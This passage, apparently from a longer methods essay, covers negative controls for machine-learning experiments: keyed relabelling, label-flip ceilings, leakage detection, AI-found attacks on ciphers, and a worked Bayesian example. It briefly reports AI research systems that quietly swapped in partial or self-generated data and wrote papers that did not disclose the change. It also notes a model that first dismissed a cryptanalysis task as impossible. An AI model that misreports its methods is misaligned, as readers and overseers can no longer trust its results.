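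In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random text. When the prompt still contained the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, the best of 32 runs improved its score on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run exceeded 23%. They conclude that random rewards can bring out a skill that the model already has but doesn't use reliably, as long as the prompt indicates which skill to use.

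The survey *Checking the Checkers* considers the question open, partly because the studies differ in prompts, clipping and models. Contamination probably contributed to the original result, since Qwen has clearly memorized much of MATH-500 and the gains largely vanished on a newer competition, AIME 2025. But contamination can't explain the gains on freshly generated problems. The survey recommends that studies include random-reward baselines, more than one model family, test problems newer than the models, and a check for contamination.

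On a keyed control, the model's expected score would instead be chance. Mao and colleagues prove that if rewards are independent of the model's answers, replacing the program that defines "correct" doesn't change the training, so the same trained model could take a test with a fresh key. If the keyed score rose anyway, the experimenter would look for a leak in the pipeline. A score at chance would leave both contamination and elicitation possible, and telling them apart requires new problems with real answers, such as those used in *Reasoning or Memorization?* and by Mao and colleagues.

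### A ceiling on the score

Luo and colleagues used known label errors to test for leakage without removing the task's rule. They invented a puzzle in which a sequence of coloured shapes is valid if it satisfies a hidden rule, such as having exactly three triangles and a red fourth symbol. They then flipped 20% or 30% of the labels at random, without telling the research systems. A program that had learned the rule perfectly would disagree with every flipped label, so its expected test accuracy would be 80% or 70%. A score clearly above that ceiling would suggest the system had seen the test labels.

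Across 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 reported four test accuracies between 97% and 100%. The logs and code showed that it had used only part of the supplied data or generated its own, without looking at the test labels. The resulting papers sometimes didn't disclose the change in data. Agent Laboratory exceeded the 70% ceiling once, with an accuracy of 71%, in a run that used only a subset of the data. Comparing these results with the ceiling was enough to detect a problem, but finding the cause required reading the code.

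Luo and colleagues also tested how much logs and code help in detecting data leakage. They gave a language model 200 research projects, half of which had leakage, most of it planted by hand. From the final papers alone, the model judged 45.5% of the projects correctly, no better than guessing. With the logs and code, it judged 80% correctly.

The ceiling is a weak test of a system that performs badly. A model that only guesses would need to know more than 60% of the test labels before its expected score exceeded 80%. With two possible labels, a more sensitive check would compare accuracy on the flipped and unflipped questions. An honest model can't tell which labels the experimenter flipped. If it gives the original label 70% of the time, it will score 70% on the unflipped questions and 30% on the flipped ones, and for any honest model the two should add up to 100%. If the model knows a share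 f of the recorded labels, then on average

accuracy on unflipped + accuracy on flipped = 1 + f

If 20% of 10,000 test questions are flipped, the standard error of this sum is about 1.25 points, so a leak of 10% would be obvious even if the model otherwise guessed.

Flipping half of the labels makes them random and lowers the accuracy ceiling to 50%. With less noise, the rule is still learnable, so one dataset can show both that the model can learn and that its score isn't suspiciously high.

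### Why the real signal has to be absent

A permutation test on the main experiment can't show whether the model learned something real or benefited from a leak. The test keeps the model's predictions fixed, shuffles the labels many times, and counts how often the shuffled labels match the predictions at least as well as the real ones do. A low p-value indicates that the predictions contain information about the labels, but that information could come from either source.

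Korkmaz's simulations make the difference clear. They covered 9,000 artificial medical datasets, some of them clean and the rest with one of four leaks. Some had a real relationship between the measurements and the outcome, and others had none. The table gives the share of datasets with 1,000 samples in which the permutation test was significant at the 5% level:

| Leak | With real signal | Without real signal |
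|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 6% |
| The patient's average outcome | 100% | 100% |
| The average outcome of the laboratory batch | 100% | 100% |
| A noisy copy of the outcome | 100% | 100% |
| A future value of a biomarker | 100% | 6% |

When the data contain a real signal, the permutation test can't distinguish clean data from data with any of the leaks. Over all sample sizes, it was significant for 84.2% of the clean datasets. In the cancer example, which uses real data, a careful analysis had an AUC (the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one) of 0.61, and one with deliberate leaks had 0.81. The test gave both a p-value of 0.002, the lowest possible with 500 shuffles.

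Three of the leaks stand out from the clean data when there is no real signal, because nothing else can then push the result above chance. A simulation can leave the signal out. In a real dataset, keyed relabelling removes it while keeping the questions, the split and the code. Shuffling the answers and retraining would also remove the signal, but an ordinary shuffle would hide the benefit of duplicates because, unlike keyed relabelling, it gives two copies of a question unrelated labels.

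The control should split the data the same way as the main experiment, since the split affects which leaks matter. In another set of simulations without a real signal, Korkmaz detected the leak through laboratory batches in 98% of datasets with three kinds of split, but in 2% when the split kept each batch together.

The control fails to detect the leaked future biomarker value for a different reason. That value is related to the outcome only through the real signal, so removing the signal also removes any information the leak could give about the outcome. A keyed control fails to detect contamination with the original answers for the same reason.

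## When the control succeeds because the hardness assumption is false

If the score stays above chance after the experimenter has ruled out every known leak, the model may be computing something about the labels that nobody thought it could compute. *What AI Cannot Solve* (2026) points out that cryptographic definitions cover every efficient algorithm, including one that an AI system runs or invents. The definitions therefore already allow for such a model, but the assumption that no efficient algorithm can predict the labels better than chance may be false.

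This can happen in four ways, and each calls for a different repair:

| Failure | What the model can do | Does a larger task help? | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters too small | Solve items of this size | Yes | Use longer keys, more rounds or more digits |
| Extra structure | Use a pattern that a plainer version of the task lacks | Partly | Remove the structure |
| Flawed construction | Get the answer without solving the hard problem | Often not | Correct the construction |
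| Refuted assumption | Perhaps nothing, if the attack costs too much | It depends on the attack | Use a task that needs a different assumption |

### Parameters that are too small

Researchers estimate a cipher's safety margin by attacking versions with fewer rounds. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had sped up the best attack of its kind on seven-round AES-128 by a factor of 200 to 800. The attack builds a large table of intermediate results and then looks values up in it. At one stage, earlier forms of the attack had to try 256 values. Claude found a fingerprint that is the same for all 256, so that stage needs only one lookup. Computing the fingerprint takes extra work, but further changes offset most of it.

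A control based on seven-round AES would remain valid despite this attack, because the attack requires the encryptions of 2¹⁰⁵ (about 4 × 10³¹) chosen inputs, whereas a learner sees perhaps a few thousand labels of one or two bits each. The attack doesn't work on the full ten rounds. *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* (Aumasson, 2026) suggests that the more significant finding may be that Claude found no stronger attack.

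Margins can also shrink suddenly. LEA is a 24-round cipher for low-power devices. The best published attack on 13 of those rounds needed 2⁹⁸ pairs of inputs and 2⁸⁶ steps. Claude's attack on the same 13 rounds needs fewer than 2³⁰ encryptions, about a billion, and takes less than an hour on a desktop computer. A learner with only a few thousand labels still couldn't run it, but a later attack may need less data, so a small number of labels isn't a reliable safeguard.

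A secret with few plausible values can also be guessed, even if the function that protects it is sound. In November 2026, a cryptographer posted a hash of the title of an unpublished paper. A hash is a short fingerprint that is easy to compute from a text but hard to reverse. In *Now It Can Be Told*, Aaronson (2026) recounts how someone used two AI models to guess plausible titles until one matched. An experimenter who publishes hashes of the test answers, to prove later that they didn't change, takes the same risk. If each hash covers one answer with two options, two guesses are enough to find it. Adding a secret 128-bit random string to each answer before hashing it prevents this.

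### Instances with extra structure

HAWK is a digital signature scheme in which the holder of a secret key can sign messages and anyone can check the signatures with the matching public key. A control could give the model HAWK public keys and ask for one bit of each corresponding secret key.

HAWK relies on a lattice, a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions. To find the secret key, an attacker has to work out how to turn one description of the lattice into another. Some lattices have symmetries. For example, a square grid looks the same after a quarter turn. Researchers had proved that an attacker who could efficiently find a suitable symmetry in HAWK's lattice could use it to attack the scheme, but they didn't know whether finding one efficiently was possible. Claude found one, and the whole attack took about 60 hours of work and cost roughly $100,000.

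The attack reduced the work of breaking HAWK-256 from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸ operations, a factor of about 67 million. HAWK-256, which Aumasson calls a toy version, would have been a bad control anyway, because a learner with a budget of 10²⁷ operations, or about 2⁹⁰, could have carried out even the old attack. HAWK-512 is a better example of how such an attack affects a control. It was designed to need 2¹²⁸ operations, and Aumasson puts its strength after the attack at no more than 2¹⁰⁸ and, speculatively, as little as 2⁸¹. Before the attack, breaking one key took about 270 billion times the learner's budget. At 2¹⁰⁸ it takes about 260,000 times the budget, and at 2⁸¹ the learner could break about 500 keys. *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026) records that HAWK had left the US standards competition by the day after the announcement.

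Extra structure can also come from how an experimenter uses a function. *CryptanalysisBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether language models can attack ciphers, includes the function behind AIMer, a signature scheme that won a South Korean competition. Each AIMer key has one secret and one public number that varies the computation, but the benchmark gives the model results for one secret with many public numbers. Each result adds equations about the secret. The models that succeeded used an elementary method instead of the more elaborate published one. Keyed relabelling also uses one secret thousands of times, so the labels must come from a function designed for repeated use.

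Noisy linear equations can be structured or unstructured. An unstructured set of 1,000 equations in 1,000 unknowns has a million random coefficients. A common structured version needs only 1,000, because it derives every equation from the first by shifting the coefficients, so that (a, b, c, d) is followed by (−d, a, b, c). This makes keys much smaller but gives attackers a pattern they could exploit. Aaronson recalls asking, when the US standards agency NIST adopted structured versions, why people wouldn't simply accept larger keys. A million coefficients would make a very long prompt, though, which is a good reason to use short questions with keyed labels instead.

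### A flawed construction on a sound assumption

A task can be easy even if the problem it is built on is as hard as believed. Olejnik and Naskrecki (2026), in *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, had AI agents generate large numbers of possible attacks and discard any that failed an exact test. They report that eight published constructions fail at settings or claims stated in the original papers, and that every failure is one level above the underlying hardness assumption.

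One of the eight is a commitment scheme, in which the sender fixes a message and reveals it later, and the recipient checks an equation to confirm that the message hasn't changed. In *AI grinding*, Olejnik explains that the check allows a multiplier of zero, which makes both sides of the equation zero and lets the sender claim any message. A factoring control has the same fault if its grader only checks that the model's two factors multiply to N, because it will then accept 1 and N.

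In another construction, an instance of size 63 turned out to be seven separate instances of size nine. If each unit of size stood for one secret bit, an attacker would need to try at most 7 × 2⁹ = 3,584 possibilities instead of 2⁶³.

Olejnik also describes an encryption scheme in which, for a whole family of permitted error distributions, a later encoding step removes the random errors meant to hide the secret. To see how, suppose an experimenter uses noisy equations modulo 15 and draws every error from −5, 0 and 5. If the true value is 14, the model receives 9, 14 or 4. All three leave a remainder of 4 when divided by 5, so the equation is exact modulo 5, and Gaussian elimination reveals the secret's remainders modulo 5. Doubling the number of unknowns would hardly slow this down.

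Some faults come from how a program prepares its input. Olejnik and Naskrecki list one in which software joins pieces of text of different lengths without marking where each ends. In keyed relabelling, dataset 4, question 17 and dataset 41, question 7 would both become "417" and get the same label. If one is an easy training question and the other a hard test question, the model can reuse the memorised answer on the test question, however strong the cipher is.

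### A refuted assumption

The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) said that the time needed to solve the hardest 3-SAT puzzles grows exponentially with the number of variables. These are the logic puzzles, with three variables per constraint, in which planted solutions leave traces. OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the hypothesis in October 2026 (Cook, 2026, *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*). A month later, *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) gave a simpler refutation.

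The refutation also speeds up many problems that translate into 3-SAT, such as finding a large set of points in a network with no two linked. According to *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026), the speedup doesn't clearly extend to problems whose solution must be a connected part of the network. The natural translation of those problems needs about n log n variables instead of n, and the speedup is too small to offset the increase.

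The exponential time hypothesis (ETH) does not justify a control on its own, because it concerns only the worst case and a control needs nearly all of its items to be hard. An algorithm that solved all but one in a million puzzles instantly and took exponential time on the rest would be consistent with ETH, but it would score almost 100% on a test of typical puzzles.

The refutation does not threaten AES either, although one can write the search for an AES key as a 3-SAT puzzle. If that puzzle has 10,000 variables, a new algorithm that solves n-variable puzzles in 2^(n/√log₂ n) steps would need about 2²⁷⁴³ steps, whereas trying every 128-bit key takes 2¹²⁸.

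The constants hidden in such formulas can be very large. In *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors*, Smart (2026) had ChatGPT work out what the refutation implies for some structured noisy equations. The resulting attack has an exponent of C × N/√log N, where N depends on the size of the problem. If C were 10 and the logarithm were base 2, the attack would beat a search of 2ᴺ possibilities only when N exceeded 2¹⁰⁰. The document rules out any practical problem size at which the attack would beat existing ones.

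Other hardness assumptions have failed at sizes people intended to use. SIKE, an encryption method meant to resist quantum computers, had passed early stages of review at NIST. AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* recounts that researchers broke it in 2022 with an hour of computation on a standard PC. A control built on SIKE in 2021 would have looked safe, but after the break almost any model with a code tool could have solved it.

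### Why the cost of an attack matters more than its fame

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattices by an internal research version of Claude, with computer-checkable proofs. Three support the security of lattice cryptography, as Martin (2026) explains in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*. The fourth gives a quantum algorithm for attacking certain structured lattices, including the kind used in NIST's new standards.

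CIRG, the panel of cryptographers that reviewed the papers, estimated that the attack would cost far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations even on the smallest versions of those standards. That is vastly more than earlier attacks need. The new attack is better only in how its cost grows. Suppose, for illustration, that an older attack takes 2^(n/2) steps and a newer one takes n^(16 log₂ n):

| n | Older attack | Newer attack |
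|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2¹²⁸ | 2¹⁰²⁴ |
| 1,024 | 2⁵¹² | 2¹⁶⁰⁰ |
| 8,192 | 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ | 2²⁷⁰⁴ |

The newer attack outperforms the older one only at sizes where both are far from feasible. The NIST standards also keep n at 256 and increase security by using more components of that size, so growth in n matters less.

Just before the papers came out, Aaronson concluded that these structured problems no longer counted as hard for quantum computers. Three days later, NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its standards. The two judgments are compatible because Aaronson was describing how the required computation grows with problem size, while NIST was assessing particular systems. Aaronson also saw no imminent danger. In *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, Knodel (2026) makes the general point that weakening a hardness assumption doesn't necessarily break a standard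 built on it.

An experimenter has even less reason to worry about this attack, since the learner has no quantum computer and is limited to about 2⁹⁰ ordinary operations. The HAWK attack may have brought HAWK-512 within that limit, although it attracted less attention and applies known techniques to one scheme. CIRG expects researchers to improve the lattice attack, so experimenters should recheck any control based on structured lattices before each new use.

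### The December disclosures

On 2 December, three US bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), announced that AI companies had found weaknesses in some cryptography now in use. They said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026), but the NSA called them "a significant threat" in a separate notice the same day. *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) notes the difference. The NSA also told operators of sensitive government systems to find and remove several older methods, though it did not say that anyone had broken them.

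In their joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that the government had been referring to their findings. They said the weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers, but they withheld their methods. *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography* (2026) reports that one cryptographer inferred from the NSA's list that 256-bit elliptic curves, a common basis for the discrete logarithm problem, were probably broken or much weaker than expected. The security firm Bitsight read the same list as only an inventory. No practical break was on public record as of 5 December.

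An experimenter can't settle that dispute but can avoid depending on it by now leaving elliptic curves out of new controls, along with factoring and ordinary discrete logarithms. The advice to switch to post-quantum standards suggests that the weaknesses are in public-key methods, not in ciphers such as AES, though the companies haven't said so.

The disclosures may also affect controls that score at chance. Both companies are strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping attack widely used cryptography, so a model may refuse a question that looks like codebreaking. Models may also give up too early. In the AES project, Claude at first dismissed the task as impossible and found its attack only after repeated encouragement. A chance score on a cipher task is therefore weak evidence that the cipher is hard to break. Keyed relabelling is less likely to trigger a refusal because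 its prompts are ordinary science questions.

### Signs of a real break

The experimenter can distinguish a break from most leaks by replacing the pseudorandom labels with physical coin flips and changing nothing else. No computation can predict the flips, so if the score stays above chance, there is still a leak. If the score falls to chance, the model was exploiting the function, its key or the program that computes the labels.

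A real break also works on fresh keys, though not necessarily equally well on all of them, because it exploits the function and not a particular key. Anthropic notes that some 13-round LEA keys are harder to recover than others. The experimenter should look at the score for each key as well as the average, since a model might solve one key in ten completely and do no better than chance on the rest.

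If a model has found a real attack, its success should depend predictably on the size of the problem. Suppose the model appears to use an attack that takes 2^(n/2) steps for an n-bit key. With 2⁴⁰ steps it can break keys of up to 80 bits, and with four times as much computation it should reach 84 bits. The experimenter can write down this prediction before testing it. A model that copies answers from a file gains nothing from extra computation and doesn't do worse with longer keys.

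The most convincing evidence that the hardness assumption is false is a key or other witness that anyone can check. For a factoring task, the two primes are enough. For keyed labels, a recovered key must reproduce every label. With 1,200 four-option questions, the labels contain 2,400 bits, so the chance that any wrong 128-bit key fits them all is less than 1 in 2²²⁰⁰. The model could still have copied the right key from somewhere instead of computing it from the labels. To rule this out, someone outside the project can draw a new key, send only the questions and training labels, and see whether the model returns that key.

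Some breaks predict labels without revealing a key. *Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?* (2026) points out that code can check these breaks too, by measuring whether they reach their claimed success rates. A score of 55% on 10,000 new two-option questions with independent labels is ten standard errors above chance.

Attacks that nobody can run are much harder to confirm. Anthropic's team could test the LEA attack by choosing a random key and recovering it within hours. Nobody can run the improved AES attack, and two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident in an idea that Claude had found in a week. If a model describes an attack on a control task, the attack can explain the model's score only if the model had enough compute to run it.

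Olejnik and Naskrecki also require at least one discriminating control for every result. For a suspected cipher break, the experimenter could repair only the supposed weakness. If the model still succeeds, that weakness wasn't the reason for its success.

### Safeguards

The simplest safeguard is to use a well-studied cipher or hash function at full strength. *Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?* observes that for decades the best analysts concentrated on a few standards, such as AES and the hash function SHA-3, and examined many lighter designs less closely. People choose those lighter designs for speed or low power use, neither of which matters for labeling only a few thousand questions.

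The experimenter can also repeat the control with labels from unrelated function families, such as AES and a keyed version of SHA-3. If the score rises on only one set of labels, the problem is probably in that function or its code. If it rises by the same amount on both, a shared leak is a much better explanation than a break of both functions.

A stronger safeguard combines two functions in every label. Let F and G be keyed functions with independently drawn keys k and k′, and define

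H(x) = F_k(x) ⊕ G_k′(x)

where ⊕ is XOR, the bit-by-bit operation that PCGs also use. For question 417 in the earlier example, AES gave the bits 10. If the second function gives 11, the label is 01, or 1, and the correct option becomes hydrogen.

H is pseudorandom if either F or G is. Suppose F is pseudorandom but someone has completely broken G, and a distinguisher D nevertheless tells H from a random function. D can then be turned into a distinguisher for F:

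1. Draw a key k′ for G.
2. Whenever D asks for the output on x, query the box for its output on x and XOR the result with G_k′(x).
3. Give D's final answer.

If the box contains F_k, D queries H. If the box contains a truly random function, D queries that function XORed with G, which is still truly random, because flipping a fixed set of bits in a uniformly random string leaves it uniformly random. So the new distinguisher has the same advantage against F as D has against H, and the only extra computation is evaluating G for each query. The same argument with F and H swapped covers the case where F is broken.

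The keys for F and G have to be independent. If F and G are the same function with the same key, every label is 0, and a model that always picks the first option scores 100%. XOR also can't fix faults outside the two functions. For example, two questions that share a number still share a label.

Even if both functions were somewhat weak, their XOR would usually be stronger. Suppose a learner could predict a bit of F and a bit of G with 60% accuracy each, and its errors were independent. It would predict the XOR of the two bits correctly when both predictions were right or both were wrong, which happens 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time.

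Many browsers already use the same principle. They combine an elliptic-curve method with a lattice method when they set up a connection, so an eavesdropper has to break both to read the traffic. CIRG also encourages systems that combine different mathematical foundations.

For a control, the second function can be one that needs no hardness assumption. A t-wise independent family, such as the polynomials described earlier, stays t-wise independent after XOR with any function whose key is drawn separately. With a large enough t, the expected score is exactly chance, even if someone breaks AES completely. AES still protects the labels if the learner sees more of them than the experimenter planned for. The combination takes little more computation than AES alone and is probably the best default.

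### Disclosing a break

If a model did break a full-strength cipher, the finding would matter far more outside the experiment than in it. The experimenter should restrict access to the model and its transcripts, have a few specialists check the result, and tell the people responsible for the cipher before publishing the method.

The HAWK case followed this pattern. Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June and published on 28 July, at the same time as a notice on NIST's public mailing list. The lattice papers caused more trouble. Anthropic shared them with several cryptographers on 16 November, and rumours, including false claims that someone had broken RSA, circulated until publication two weeks later. Aaronson saw no reason to hold the papers back once the rumours had started, because the attack posed no imminent threat. That argument doesn't apply to the weaknesses disclosed in December,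 which affect systems in use.

CIRG also asks AI laboratories to report which systems resisted attack and how much effort went into each attempt. Controls on full-strength ciphers could add to that record if experimenters published chance-level scores along with the compute budget, the tools and the number of labels. The easy-to-hard study needn't wait for any disclosure, because the experimenter can rerun the control with coin flips and publish the result without mentioning the cipher.

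## From result to verdict: a worked case

When a negative control scores above chance, the experimenter has to decide what to check, in what order, and when the evidence is good enough to act on. This section uses an invented experiment with made-up numbers to show how those decisions might go.

### The plan

An experimenter wants to know whether training a language model on easy science questions improves its answers to hard ones. The model can run code. There are 3,300 hard questions with four options each, and the experimenter uses 300 at first and keeps 3,000 in reserve. The experiment has four arms:

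- **Real questions.** The model answers the hard questions without training, after training on 160 easy questions, and after training on 160 hard ones.
- **Keyed relabelling.** The questions stay the same, but AES with a fresh key chooses the correct options. The expected score is 25%.
- **Key revealed.** Each prompt also contains the code that identifies the keyed answer, so the score should be close to 100%.
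- **Learnable rule.** The longest option is always correct. Training on easy questions should teach the model this rule.

Before running anything, the experimenter fixes a decision table. The key-revealed arm passes at 95% and the learnable-rule arm at 80%.

| Positive arms | 90% interval for the keyed control | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Either one fails | Any | No verdict: repair the fault and rerun every arm |
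| Both pass | Entirely within 23–27% | Pass: report the real gain and the control's upper limit |
| Both pass | Includes 25% but extends outside 23–27% | Undecided: add keys |
| Both pass | Entirely above 25% and extends past 27% | Alarm: hold back the real result and start the checks |
| Both pass | Entirely below 25% and extends below 23% | Look for reversed labels or a grader that rejects valid answers |

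The two-point margin is a fifth of the ten-point gain the experimenter hopes to find. The table doesn't include the actual gain, so a favorable result can't loosen the standard.

On the real questions, the model scores 44% without training, 54% after easy training and 57% after hard training, so the SGR is 10/13, or 77%. It scores 98% in the key-revealed arm and 91% in the learnable-rule arm. On the keyed control, the easy-trained model gets 93 of 300 questions right, or 31%, with an interval of 26.6% to 35.4%. According to the table, an interval in this range is an alarm.

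With one key and 300 questions, the interval extends about four points on either side of the score, which is too wide to establish a pass. This first run uses little compute and is meant only to catch large faults.

### The order of checks

The experimenter works down a list that starts with the cheapest checks:

1. Send random and constant answers through the grader.
2. Search for duplicate questions and train a classifier on the metadata.
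3. Draw fresh keys on a separate machine, cut the model's tools off from the answers, and repeat the control.
4. Lock the analysis plan and run the control once on the 3,000 reserved questions.
5. Replace AES with another function and change nothing else.
6. Have someone outside the project draw a key and send only the questions and training labels.
7. Ask specialists to look for an attack in the model's transcripts.

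The experimenter finds no problems with the grader or the questions, and now puts the probability of leakage at 60%, measurement error at 39%, and a false hardness assumption at 1%. The probability of measurement error starts high because the experimenter can't tell from a single key how much the score varies between keys.

The experimenter uses Bayes' rule to update these numbers after each test result. This means multiplying the probability of each explanation by its likelihood (the probability of that result if the explanation is true), then rescaling the products to add up to 100%.

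Five fresh keys give an average score of 30%, so the effect survives. The experimenter judges that this would happen 5% of the time with a leak, 10% of the time with measurement error, and 95% of the time if the model can really predict AES labels. The products are

- 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.0300 for leakage
- 0.39 × 0.10 = 0.0390 for measurement error
- 0.01 × 0.95 = 0.0095 for a false hardness assumption

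They add up to 0.0785. Dividing each by this total gives 38%, 50% and 12%.

Measurement error is now the leading explanation, and the locked rerun is the best test of it. Ten times as many questions reduce the random error from sampling questions by a factor of about three, and a locked plan leaves no room to pick the best checkpoint. The model scores 30.4%. The experimenter then replaces AES with a keyed version of the hash function SHA-3, and the score falls to 25.2%. Each cell below gives the likelihood and then the updated probability:

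| Result | Leakage | Measurement error | False hardness assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| First alarm | 60% | 39% | 1% |
| Survives fresh keys | 0.05 → 38% | 0.10 → 50% | 0.95 → 12% |
| Survives the locked rerun | 0.90 → 74% | 0.01 → 1% | 0.95 → 25% |
| Vanishes without AES | 0.10 → 24% | 0.10 → 0.3% | 0.95 → 76% |

The locked rerun makes a break more probable only by nearly ruling out measurement error. It hardly helps distinguish a leak from a break, since the result would persist in either case. Most of the evidence for telling those two apart comes from the fresh keys and the change of function.

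### How firm is the 76%?

The answer depends heavily on the starting probability of a false hardness assumption. The next table varies it and keeps leakage and measurement error in the same proportion to each other:

| Starting probability | After the locked rerun | After replacing AES |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.3% | 3% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 24% |
| 1% | 25% | 76% |
| 5% | 63% | 94% |
| 10% | 78% | 97% |

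The split of the remaining 99% between leakage and measurement error matters much less. Starting with 39% for leakage and 60% for measurement error would raise the final figure only from 76% to 83%.

The likelihoods are as open to question as the starting probabilities. The 0.05 for a leak that survives fresh keys is reasonable only because the experimenter has already removed duplicates. A model can exploit duplicates under any key, so without that step the likelihood might be 0.90, and the final probability of a break would be 15%. The locked rerun can't detect a grader that accepts wrong answers, so the 0.01 for measurement error depends on the earlier check of the grader.

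Treating the three results as independent when multiplying their likelihoods is a subtler mistake. A leak that has survived new keys and new questions is unusual. It may well run through the program that computes the AES labels, in which case it would also disappear when the experimenter changes the function. If the likelihood of this last result under leakage is 0.50 instead of 0.10, the probability of a break is 39%, and leakage is again the better explanation. The likelihood at each step should therefore be the probability of the new result given all the earlier results.

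### What the attacks of 2026 should change

The starting probability is the share of such alarms that a weakness in AES would cause, not the probability that AES is weak. Suppose one control in ten raises an alarm because of a leak or measurement error, and there is a 1 in 100,000 chance that the model can predict AES labels. Then about one alarm in 10,000 comes from a real break, which is the 0.01% in the table. If the control instead used a problem with a 1% chance that the model could solve it, a break would account for about 9% of alarms.

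For full-strength AES or SHA-3, the public record still supports a very low figure. Aumasson argues that the designers of such functions deliberately remove any mathematical structure an attacker could reason about. The hash function BLAKE3, for example, is a long sequence of XORs, additions and rotations, and because it mixes XOR with addition, neither operation gives a simple description of the whole. Most known attacks rely on differences in the input that produce unusually likely differences in the output, and researchers have already searched for these thoroughly. Anthropic's results are consistent with this. Besides the attacks on shortened AES and LEA, Claude found a practical attack on 6 of the 32 rounds of the cipher Serpent, and gains of less than a factor of ten on the cipher Salsa20 and the hash functions Poseidon and SHA-1.

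Aumasson wrote this in July and also expected language models to break none of the established schemes. The December disclosures make that broader prediction look doubtful, although finding a weakness in a scheme doesn't necessarily mean breaking it. The disclosures don't contradict the argument about ciphers and hash functions.

The disclosures are hard to turn into a number for any one function because the US government won't say which encryption is affected (Soghoian, 2026, *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*). The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda suspects an attack that runs on ordinary computers, because a new quantum algorithm would pose no such threat without better quantum computers (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). Such an attack would matter for a control because the learner has only ordinary computers. Anthropic and OpenAI also each found weaknesses independently,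 which suggests that another strong model could find them too. Both companies now plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, several years ahead of their earlier schedules.

A starting probability of 5% or 10% seems reasonable for a control based on elliptic curves. It might be somewhat lower for factoring and ordinary discrete logarithms, though Valsorda says only that RSA "might" be fine as an interim solution. The probability needs to rise less for structured lattices, because CIRG reports no improvement in ordinary attacks on the mainstream systems.

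The figure for a home-made construction should be higher than the figure for the function inside it. Earlier in 2026, Aumasson had language models check the security proofs in papers from Eurocrypt, a leading cryptography conference, and the models found errors in most of them. An error in a proof removes the reason for trusting the result, though the result may still be true.

The 1% in the worked case is therefore generous for AES. Starting from 0.01%, the same three results leave leakage at 96%.

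### Why cheap tests come first, and when to stop

With the experimenter's numbers, the effect would disappear under fresh keys in 92% of alarms. The experimenter would not need to study the cipher further in those cases, because the probability that the hardness assumption is false would be about 0.05%. The effect would persist through both the fresh keys and the locked rerun in 3.6% of all alarms, and in 1.1% of all alarms it would persist through both but disappear when the function changes.

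Suppose testing fresh keys takes 5 hours, the locked rerun 50, the change of function another 50, and a specialist review 400. The last figure is in line with Anthropic's experience, since its researchers spent several hundred hours learning enough cryptography to check Claude's AES attack. If each step follows only when the previous result calls for it, the expected cost per alarm is

5 + 0.0785 × 50 + 0.0364 × 50 + 0.0113 × 400 ≈ 15 hours

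Calling in the specialists first would cost 400 hours every time, and 99 times in 100 there would be nothing for them to find.

An experimenter can stop testing when no likely result of the next test would change the decision. For the easy-to-hard study, this point usually comes early. Once a repaired control passes with fresh keys, the experimenter can rerun the real arms with the same repair and report the result, even without knowing exactly how the old leak occurred. In the worked case, the score of 25.2% with SHA-3 suggests that the rest of the pipeline is sound. The study can continue with SHA-3 or coin flips as soon as enough keys meet the margin.

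Concluding that AES is broken requires much stronger evidence. A probability of 76% justifies restricting access to the transcripts and continuing the tests, but it leaves almost a one-in-four chance of a leak. Suppose the model also succeeds with a key drawn by an outsider, and that this success has a probability of 0.02 under leakage, 0.01 under measurement error and 0.95 under a break. The probability of a break then rises to 99%. For an experimenter who started at 0.01%, it rises only to about 60%, and a recovered key that anyone can check would be stronger evidence than further scores.

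Early announcements are hard to take back. Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, responded to the NSA's notice with a post that urged people not to underestimate it and named RSA and elliptic curves. Shostack (2026), in *Pointers to cryptographic analysis*, records that Prince then backed away from this and told people to follow the NSA's guidelines, but by then the first post had already drawn attention among security specialists.

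### When the control scores at chance

Suppose the first keyed run had scored 26%. Its interval would include 25% but extend outside the margin, so the decision table would require more keys. With 20 keys and all 3,300 hard questions, the average is 25.4%, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points between keys. The 90% interval runs from 24.7% to 26.1%, so the control passes.

On the keyed questions, the faults that the control shares with the real experiment add at most about 1.1 points in total. These faults include repeated questions, prompts that mark the correct option, a lenient grader, and choosing the best checkpoint. They can't explain a ten-point gain unless they have a much larger effect on the real questions.

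After a pass, contamination, elicitation, clues in the options and annotators' habits could still explain that gain. The pass makes it more likely that the gain reflects something about the questions and their real answers, but it doesn't show that the model learned a method from the easy questions.

How much a pass should reassure anyone depends on whether the control could have failed. Suppose the experimenter thinks there is a 30% chance of a serious leak. A sound pipeline passes 95% of the time, and a leaky one passes 10% of the time because the control usually detects the leak. After a pass, the probability of a leak is

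(0.30 × 0.10) / (0.30 × 0.10 + 0.70 × 0.95) ≈ 4%

Suppose a bug prevents training from changing the model. Repeated questions can't help a model that never learns from them, so the control passes 95% of the time whether or not the split leaks. A pass therefore leaves the probability of a leak of this kind at 30%. The learnable-rule arm would catch this bug, but the key-revealed arm, which exposes a grader that loses valid replies, would not. This is why the decision table requires both positive arms to pass.

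### Subtracting the control's gain

If a control scores a few points too high, subtracting the excess from the real gain can overcorrect. The same fault can add fewer points to the real score than to the control's, as in the earlier example of repeated questions.

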